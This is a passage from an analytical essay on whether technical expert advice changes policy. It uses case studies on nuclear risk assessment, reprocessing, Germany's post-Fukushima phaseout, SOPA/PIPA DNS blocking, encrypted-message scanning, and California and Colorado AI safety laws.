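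The law's supporters also had economic goals, including more competitive farms and crops that cope better with drought. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists patents and organic farming among the unresolved issues and notes that the EU still has no comparable route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. Officials also have to decide what evidence a developer must provide to show that a plant belongs in category 1. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules adoption of those requirements for early 2028.

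### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear regulators cannot learn much about serious accidents by counting them, because there have been so few. In the 1960s, US regulators relied on fixed design rules instead. They chose a set of accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and required each plant to withstand them even if one piece of safety equipment failed. The rules did not require anyone to estimate how likely each accident was, and they largely left out accidents with several failures at once.

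Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often an accident will happen by combining the probabilities of the events that would together cause it. Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once every 20 years, and its backup generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. The chance of both in a given year is 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000. If cooling depends on electricity, that is also the yearly chance of losing cooling.

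Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a plant has a generator that fails once in 100 attempts. Adding a second generator with the same failure rate would make the plant 100 times safer only if nothing could disable both. Suppose also that a flood disables all the generators in one of every 1,000 power losses.

| Backup | Chance that all generators fail | Plant loses all power once every |
|---|---|---|
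| One generator | 1 in 100 | 2,000 years |
| Two generators, no shared weakness | 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 years |
| Two generators, both at risk from a flood | 11 in 10,000 | 18,000 years |
| Three generators, all at risk from a flood | 10 in 10,000 | 20,000 years |

Moving one of the plant's two backup generators to higher ground would make the plant about 10 times safer, while buying a third would hardly help. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded almost all the backup generators. An official can use a calculation like this to decide where to spend money on safety, but not to decide whether one total loss of power in 200,000 years is acceptable.

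### The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large study to apply this method to nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it. The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once every 20,000 years of operation, or once every 200 years with 100 reactors running. It estimated that most meltdowns would kill few people, and its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

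The study also found that small leaks, equipment faults and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had worried about most.

Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the study had missed possible accidents and understated their effects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978, the group endorsed the general method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not determine whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

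Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study had identified this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as important. Official investigators then urged the NRC to use the method more.

In 1988, the NRC asked every plant to look for its weak points, which most did with a probabilistic assessment. In 1995, it adopted a policy of using the method more widely alongside its existing rules. Guidance from 1998 explains when a company may use such an assessment to justify changing a plant's license. A change that adds less than about one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage counts as very small, but the company must also show that the plant keeps several layers of protection. Regulators call this approach "risk-informed"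 because the estimate is only one factor they consider.

The NRC could reject the study's total and still use its method. If the analysts missed an important way for a plant to fail, the total is wrong, but a comparison between two known weaknesses, such as a valve and a generator, can still be useful. This fits the third hypothesis well, since the NRC changed how it wrote rules without deciding that reactors were safer than it had thought.

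But the accident probably did more than the study to start this change. The industry later had its own reason to support it, because a plant could save money by dropping requirements that did little for safety.

### Carter's decision on reprocessing

Jimmy Carter had trained for the US Navy's nuclear submarine program, and in 1952 he helped take apart a damaged reactor in Canada. In April 1977, as president, he indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

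About 1% of used nuclear fuel is plutonium, which power companies can make into new fuel and governments can make into bombs. The rest includes material so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle the used fuel. Reprocessing separates the plutonium from this material, which makes it easier to steal. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

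Carter continued to support ordinary reactors, even after Three Mile Island. He restricted only the step that made bomb material easier to get, as one might expect from someone who understood the fuel cycle. His concern was the spread of nuclear weapons, so estimates of reactor accidents had little to do with the decision.

But Gerald Ford, a lawyer with no nuclear training, had reached nearly the same position as Jimmy Carter six months earlier. In October 1976, he announced that reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could overcome the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. Both presidents had advisers who could explain the chemistry, and India's 1974 nuclear test had made the danger more obvious to everyone. Britain and France, whose experts knew at least as much about reprocessing, continued it.

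Cheap uranium also made the decision easier, because companies had little need for recycled fuel. Ronald Reagan lifted the restriction in 1981, but no company built a commercial reprocessing plant in the decades that followed. Carter's training may have helped him explain the policy, but the comparison with Ford gives no reason to think it determined his choice.

### Merkel's reversal after Fukushima

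Angela Merkel had a doctorate in quantum chemistry and had been the minister responsible for nuclear safety in the 1990s. In the fall of 2010, as chancellor, she extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, she suspended the extension for three months and had the oldest reactors shut down. She then sought advice from two commissions, which answered different questions.

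| | Reactor Safety Commission | Ethics Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Mainly nuclear safety specialists | Politicians, academics, clergy and business leaders |
| Question | How well would German reactors withstand extreme events? | Should Germany keep using nuclear power, and how could it stop? |
| Answer in May 2011 | Better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts, but some older reactors were poorly protected against aircraft crashes | Germany should close all its reactors within about ten years |

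The safety specialists did not recommend closing every reactor. The Ethics Commission based its recommendation on whether the risks of nuclear power were acceptable, and did not claim to have found a fault that the specialists had missed. Some of its members thought that no benefit could justify a disaster without clear limits in space or time. Others were willing to weigh nuclear power against the alternatives, but thought that Germany had less risky ways to produce electricity.

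Merkel gave parliament a somewhat different reason in June. She said she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she had been convinced that it would not materialize in a technologically advanced country with high safety standards. For her, the issue was whether anyone could rely on calculations of the probability of an earthquake like Japan's, rather than whether Germany could have one.

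That kind of doubt can greatly change an estimate of risk. Suppose specialists calculate that a reactor will have a severe accident once in 100,000 years, and an official thinks there is a 1% chance that they missed something and the true rate is once in 1,000 years. The official's estimate should then be about once in 50,000 years. If Fukushima leads the official to raise the chance of such a mistake to 20%, the estimate becomes about once in 4,800 years. The estimated risk rises about tenfold, although no one has learned anything new about the reactor.

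By her own account, Merkel came to trust the probabilities less and so became less willing to accept the risk. Her scientific education may have made that argument come naturally to her. But she already knew about the Chernobyl disaster and the limits of such calculations when she extended the reactors' lives only months earlier.

The obvious alternative explanation is that Merkel acted for political reasons. Most Germans opposed nuclear power, and the state of Baden-Württemberg, which her party had governed for almost 58 years, was about to vote. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with industry leaders, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, linked the suspension to the coming state elections, but he said the minutes had misquoted him. Merkel's party lost the state to a coalition led by the Greens.

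In June 2011, Germany's parliament voted by a large majority to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. In 2002, Merkel's predecessor, Gerhard Schröder, a lawyer, had already signed into law a phaseout that would have ended at about the same time.

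## Choosing rules for the internet and AI

At Asilomar, biologists thought of a safeguard that made a pause unnecessary. Engineers who advise lawmakers on the internet have more often warned that the tool lawmakers have chosen will not work or will cause a different kind of harm. A lawmaker who believes them can drop the tool and stay just as worried about the original danger. Such a change would support the third hypothesis, unless company lobbying or public protest explains it better.

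### How domain blocking works

In May 2011, US senators introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), which targeted foreign websites that sold counterfeit goods or pirated films. The House version, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), followed in October. Both bills would have let courts order payment companies and advertisers to stop doing business with such a site, and order internet providers to block it through the domain name system (DNS).

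Computers find each other by number, but people use names such as "senate.gov". DNS is the directory that turns names into numbers. When someone types a name, their computer sends it to a DNS server, which usually belongs to their internet provider. That server sends back the number, first getting it from a server that the site's owner controls if it doesn't already have it. Under PIPA, if a customer typed the name of a banned site, the provider's server would instead send back the number of a page with a government notice.

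Criminals can use the same trick to send a bank's customers to a copy of its website. The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) are meant to stop them. The owner of a name adds a digital signature to the answer, and the customer's browser checks it. Nobody else, including the internet provider, can produce that signature. *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* (Crocker, Dagon and colleagues, 2011) explained to lawmakers why DNSSEC conflicts with blocking.

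| The provider's server returns | Browser without DNSSEC | Browser with DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|
| The site's true number | Opens the site | Checks the signature and opens the site |
| The number of a government notice | Shows the notice | Rejects the answer as a forgery |
| No answer | Shows an error | Shows an error, but can't tell a court order from an attack |

A browser that accepted an unsigned notice would also accept a criminal's forgery. Refusing to answer is a problem too, because if browsers fell back on unsigned answers when signed ones were missing, an attacker could block the signed answer and supply a false one.

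The five engineers also thought that blocking would do little against piracy, because the site itself would stay online. A user could switch to a foreign DNS server by changing one setting, and a pirate site could make the change automatically with a line of code. When US authorities seized the domain rojadirecta.com, its replacement, rojadirecta.es, soon had about as much traffic as the original. People who switched servers would also be trusting an unknown operator to direct them to the right address for other sites, including their bank's.

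This advice concerned the drawbacks and benefits of one tool. The engineers did not object to the bill's aims, and they suggested relying on its other measures.

### Fourteen months of warnings

In November 2010, Kleiman warned the Senate Judiciary Committee in *How S.3804 Breaks the Internet* (2010) that an earlier version of PIPA would interfere with DNSSEC. Kleiman worked for the organization that runs the .org domain. The five engineers published their paper six months later. In October 2011, one of them, Paul Vixie, wrote in CircleID (2011) that they had sent a further letter to both houses of Congress. He noted that all five owned copyrights.

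In November 2011, Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons and cybersecurity, gave the warning that was hardest to dismiss as self-interested. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic representative from California who opposed SOPA, had asked for its assessment. Sandia concluded that the bills would harm cybersecurity, delay DNSSEC and fail to control piracy, according to *Lofgren Releases Sandia Labs Letter on SOPA* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2011).

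None of this persuaded the House Judiciary Committee, which had held hearings without calling any technical experts. In December it defeated an amendment to remove DNS blocking, as eWeek's *House Defeats Amendment to Drop DNS Blocking From Stop Online Piracy Act* reports. Jason Chaffetz, a Republican, told colleagues who did not know what DNSSEC was that they didn't know what they were doing. Mel Watt, a Democrat who voted to keep the provision, said he was not the person to argue about the technology but thought the security experts were exaggerating.

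Watt had some reason for his position. A legislator who can't follow a technical argument has to judge the people making it, and many of the loudest critics had money at stake. Public Knowledge, a group that opposed the bill, complained that another member had given up weighing the rival experts because "there's a lot of money around". As in the reactor example, distrust had reduced the likelihood ratio almost to 1. A member who understood DNSSEC could have checked the argument regardless of who was paying for it.

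The sponsors backed down on DNS blocking in January 2012. On January 12, Patrick Leahy, the Democratic senator behind PIPA, proposed that the government study the measure before using it. The next day, Lamar Smith, SOPA's Republican sponsor, said he would remove the provision from his bill. On January 14, the White House warned that DNS filtering posed "a real risk to cybersecurity" and would leave pirated goods accessible, according to ABC News' *White House Responds to Online Piracy Petitions* (2012). The president's cybersecurity coordinator was one of the three officials who signed the White House statement.

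### What changed the sponsors' minds

The sponsors changed their measures against piracy but were no less worried about it, as the third hypothesis predicts. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Smith to Remove DNS Blocking from SOPA* (2012), Smith promised to keep looking for ways to stop foreign sites from selling illegal goods, and he kept the measures on payments, advertising and search engines. Leahy regretted that the police would not have the blocking tool.

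It is unclear whether technical understanding changed how officials judged the risks of DNS blocking. TheDomains' *While You Are Watching SOPA Leahy Presses on With Protect IP* (2012) prints Leahy's full statement, in which he called DNS blocking "a highly technical issue" but doubted the engineers. He reasoned that internet providers would not support the bill if it caused the problems its opponents described. Smith said he had consulted "industry groups". Officials can apparently drop a tool because experts object to it, even if they don't believe the experts.

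The timing also suggests that officials did not change position simply because they learned more about the technology. The main technical arguments had been public since May 2011, and in December the House committee had still voted to keep the blocking provisions. Little technical evidence appeared in the four weeks before Smith changed course, but political pressure grew quickly. Technology companies were campaigning against both bills, and their trade association, CCIA, used the engineers' warnings to argue its own case, for example in *Judiciary Committee May Study Cybersecurity Provision Before Implementing It* (2012). On January 13, six members of Leahy's committee asked the Senate's leader for a delay.

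On January 18, Wikipedia and thousands of other websites went dark or displayed protest banners, and two days later the leaders of both chambers put the bills aside. The protest came too late to have caused the decision to drop DNS blocking, although the sponsors knew it was coming. Aaronson and Uhler (2012), in *Anti Piracy Bill Worries Tech Industry in Texas*, reported by January 16 that the House majority leader had already promised not to bring SOPA to the floor until members' main concerns were resolved.

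Political pressure most likely forced the sponsors to make a concession, and the engineers' warnings made DNS blocking the obvious one. Advice from the government's own security officials probably helped, because those officials had no stake in online advertising.

Some observers thought the critics had overstated their case. ITIF (2012), a technology policy think tank, said most critics were mistaken about the bills. Brookings' *Cybersecurity in the Balance* rejected the claim that the bills would "break the Internet", but found that they would add three new security risks. Later experience does not settle who was right. Britain and dozens of other countries now block pirate sites, and the internet still works there. But browsers never widely adopted DNSSEC checks, so the worst conflict between those checks and blocking has had little chance to occur. In January 2025, Lofgren herself introduced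 a bill that would let US courts order the blocking of foreign pirate sites.

### Encryption and scanning on the device

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company that carries the message can't read it, and neither can anyone who breaks into the company's computers. This protects journalists, patients and businesses, but also people who share images of child sexual abuse.

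Governments have been looking for a way around this for more than thirty years. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two government agencies each kept half of a spare key. Police with legal authorization could combine the halves and listen. In 1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data the police needed to find the right key, which would keep the police out while leaving the calls encrypted. The government eventually gave up on the chip, but it was still worried about criminals using encryption and proposed other spare-key systems for several more years. Blaze's discovery is not the only explanation for the chip's failure. Civil liberties groups had also campaigned against it, and few customers wanted a phone with a government key.

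The main recent proposal is to scan messages on the phone before encryption. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of each picture and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. The phone can report any match. Supporters see the method as a compromise because it leaves the encryption intact.

In October 2021, more than a dozen prominent security experts called the phone scanning planned by Apple and the E.U. "dangerous technology" (Browning, 2021, *Cybersecurity Experts Sound Alarm on Apple and E.U. Phone Scanning Plans*). Users can't see which images the software looks for, so a government could add political ones. Criminals who took control of the software could also use it to spy on people.

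Not all specialists agreed. In 2022, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical experts in the British intelligence services, argued that there was no reason why scanning on the device could not be safe in many situations. Lawmakers who wanted to continue could therefore find support from experts.

### Britain's "technically feasible" condition

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a messaging service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, or to do its best to develop some. The encrypted messaging services WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave the country than weaken their encryption. In September 2023, shortly before the bill became law, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy.

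Statewatch, which opposes scanning, treated this as a concession in its *Statement to EU countries* and thought the technology would probably never exist. The government denied changing its policy, and the power stayed in the Act. This let both sides claim success. Security experts could say the government had accepted the limits of today's technology, and ministers could say the power was ready for when those limits disappeared.

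The government had not changed its view of the danger and had barely changed the legal power it proposed. Technical advice mainly affected when Ofcom could use that power. WhatsApp and Signal had also threatened to leave the UK just as ministers needed to finish the bill, so it is hard to separate the effect of the advice from that of the threat.

### The EU's regulation on child sexual abuse

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order online services, including encrypted ones, to search for child sexual abuse material. The orders would cover known images, new ones and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Organizations and security experts objected the next day, in Article 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022). More than 300 researchers signed a letter in July 2023, according to EDRi's *Open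 letter* (2023), and over 500 signed another in September 2025, according to TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors*.

One of their arguments was about accuracy, and its strength depends on what the software is looking for. In an example where all the figures are invented, a service carries 1 billion images a day, of which 5,000 are known abuse images and 5,000 are new ones. Fingerprint matching wrongly flags one innocent image in 100 million, while software that judges unfamiliar images wrongly flags one in 1,000. Each method finds 90% of its targets.

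| | Abuse images found | Innocent images flagged | Share of flagged images that show abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching known images | 4,500 | 10 | 99.8% |
| Judging new images | 4,500 | 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

The police could investigate the first set of reports, but the second would send them more family photos than they could check. Muffett, in *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, quotes the 2025 letter's broader claim that no filter can detect known and new material among hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy. For known images, false alarms are less of a concern than offenders evading the matching by slightly altering a picture. The security objection applies to both methods because it does not depend on how often the software is wrong.

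### The case for scanning

Scanning already finds a great deal of abuse on services that are not end-to-end encrypted. In December 2020, a change in EU privacy law led Facebook to stop searching private messages in the EU. Over the next 18 weeks, EU-related reports to the US center that collects them fell by 58%. A report does not always lead to a child's rescue, and one image can generate many reports, but the fall shows how much the police depend on a few companies' searches. Sharing an image also violates the child in it again, so finding old images is worthwhile even when the abuser is already in prison.

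The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 to make voluntary scanning lawful again. It lapsed on April 3, 2026, after lawmakers failed to agree on an extension. ECLAG's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* reports that over 245 organizations condemned the failure. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) calls for a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection. Such a basis would not by itself require anyone to weaken encryption, so the scientists' strongest objection does not apply to it.

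### Where the EU proposal stood in December 2026

The proposal has changed a lot since 2022. In 2023, the European Parliament took the position that a judge should approve any order to scan and that encrypted messages should be exempt. In November 2025, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the obligation to scan from its own version. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) warned that the new text would still pressure services to scan "voluntarily".

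In June, Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the Council wanted to let services scan all their users voluntarily, while Parliament wanted to require scans, but only of suspects. By then, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted content. In July, the EU revived the temporary exemption until April 3, 2028, without extending it to encrypted messages.

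The governments did not agree among themselves either. At least nine countries favored letting services look for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of November 18 described in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Others wanted to leave out grooming or allow searches only for known images.

Even the exemption for encryption was in doubt by early December. The German bar association warned that Ireland, then chairing the Council, had proposed removing the express protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The association thought this could allow scanning on users' phones. Nearly 600 scientists had just signed another letter (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). Negotiators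 hoped to finish on December 8.

Officials were still concerned about abuse when they changed the policy instrument. In June 2026, EU negotiators agreed on a separate law that creates new offenses and gives prosecutors more time to bring cases, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Scientists' advice may have contributed to the change, since the proposal moved in the direction they wanted, but public protest is at least as plausible a reason for the Council's retreat. In October 2025, after a large public campaign, the German government came out against scanning without suspicion, and the Council could hardly get a majority without Germany. Parliament's position was also precarious, since it rejected the automated assessment of unknown images by a single vote in March 2026.

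### Why the objections did not end the proposals

The scientists objected to a tool in their letters, but the problem it was meant to solve remained. SOPA's sponsors could drop DNS blocking and still have measures on payments and advertising that the engineers supported. Lawmakers who want to find abuse in encrypted messages, however, have no substitute that would detect as much of it. Police can follow up reports from users, infiltrate groups or search a suspect's phone, but they need a lead to do so.

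Each time the temporary exemption was about to expire, lawmakers also had to act or take the blame for letting it lapse. Campaigners could point to a specific harm on a specific day, whereas a security weakness might harm people at some unknown future time.

The government leading the negotiations also changes, because the chair of the Council rotates every six months, and each new chair can try its own draft. Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland held the chair in turn from July 2025. An expert letter that persuades one chair does not bind the next. Within a government, the policing and justice ministries may also disagree. Reuter describes campaigners appealing to Germany's justice minister because, they said, the interior ministry was supporting voluntary scanning of people who were not under suspicion.

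Finally, part of the dispute is about values, and more letters from cryptographers wouldn't settle that part. Two ministers could agree that scanning would find 1,000 more abusers a year and expose 100,000 innocent people's photos to strangers, and still vote differently.

### California's first AI safety bill

With AI, lawmakers had even less agreement among specialists to rely on. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Andrew Ng, equally prominent in the field, opposed it. Critics feared the bill would make developers reluctant to publish models for others to download and modify, since developers can't control what people do with a model after its release.

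The bill covered models that took over $100 million and more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That many operations would take 10,000 chips almost four months if each chip did a million billion a second. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage.

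Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill would regulate models based on their size and cost instead of how people would use them. He said a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. He asked three academics to help develop better rules: Li, the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court.

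Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one, with some details removed | Write, follow and publish one, with some details removed |
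| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, after publishing a report on the model |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
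| Maximum penalty | Share of the model's computing cost: 10%, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Both bills protected employees who report dangers. The main difference is that California moved from a safety standard to a disclosure duty. SB 1047 made developers responsible for keeping the risk reasonable and backed this with penalties, while SB 53 requires them to tell the public and the state what they are doing about the risk.

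### What the expert report contributed

The academics' group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report that June. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that governments collect incident reports, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and that thresholds not normally rely on computing power alone. It did not endorse any bill.

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, already protected whistleblowers before the draft report appeared, so that provision didn't come from the report. But the early version had no requirements to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiener added both in July, three weeks after the final report, and said he was following its recommendations. This is good evidence that the report affected the bill, though Wiener may also have used the report as political cover for provisions he had wanted since 2024.

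The report had less effect on outside checks. Wiener's July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators. The law also kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a revenue test, which is an even weaker indicator of how dangerous a model is. A small company with a dangerous biological model could escape the main duties under either bill. Newsom signed SB 53 despite this, so the technical objection in his veto message was probably not his main reason for rejecting SB 1047.

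Concern about the danger does not seem to have fallen. The final report warned that evidence that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons had grown since the March draft. California adopted a milder rule after this more worrying assessment, which fits the third hypothesis and rules out the idea that the state chose disclosure because experts had found AI safe.

Lobbying is a strong rival explanation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. By 2025, the largest developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so they could easily accept a law that required them to continue. Anthropic, one of these developers, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Newsom could have reached the same compromise by asking which rules the industry would tolerate. The report may have mattered most because it gave lawmakers and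 companies a text they could both cite.

### When the experts work for the companies

Companies know more than anyone else about what their AI systems can do and which tests are practical. Legislatures may need their help to write rules that can be followed, but relying on it may produce rules that favor the companies. In July 2024, Anthropic proposed detailed changes to SB 1047, and in August the legislature adopted several of them, including one that limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that companies should have room to experiment with safety measures that nobody yet knew how to specify. The argument is reasonable, since no established test can show that a model is safe, but the change also reduced Anthropic's legal exposure.

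Academics can have interests too. Before Newsom chose her, Li had co-founded an AI company, World Labs, and publicly opposed SB 1047. A legislator should therefore give the report's preference for disclosure less weight than the same conclusion from someone who had supported SB 1047. The report may still be right, and Li's two co-leaders had different backgrounds.

Colorado made a similar change in 2026, when it switched to a disclosure-based AI law. Its 2024 law had required companies to take reasonable care that systems used for decisions on jobs, loans and housing did not discriminate. A task force that included technology companies, consumer groups and academics had studied that law and reported in February 2025.

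Suppose a bank's AI system scores loan applicants, and 90% of one group and 70% of another would repay. If a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups, then unless the predictions are perfect, the average scores of good borrowers, bad borrowers, or both will differ between the groups. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness the law requires, and engineers aren't trained to answer that.

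But the task force remained firmly divided over the duty of care and did not agree to replace it, and businesses spent two years pressing the state to weaken the law. Colorado therefore changed the type of rule it used after receiving expert advice, but there is no good evidence that the advice caused the change. Lawmakers could also have addressed the difficulty by choosing one measure of fairness and setting a limit, which would have required more technical work and been less welcome to the companies.

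Officials can check whether advisers are arguing against their own interests. The engineers who opposed DNS blocking owned copyrights and supported the rest of PIPA, so their objection was more credible than the same objection from a search company. This check is less reliable for AI companies, because a large developer may support an expensive rule that hurts its smaller rivals more. There is little sign of that in SB 53, since its main duties don't apply to smaller companies. The more likely risk with SB 53 is that large developers helped produce a rule that requires little of them beyond what they already did.
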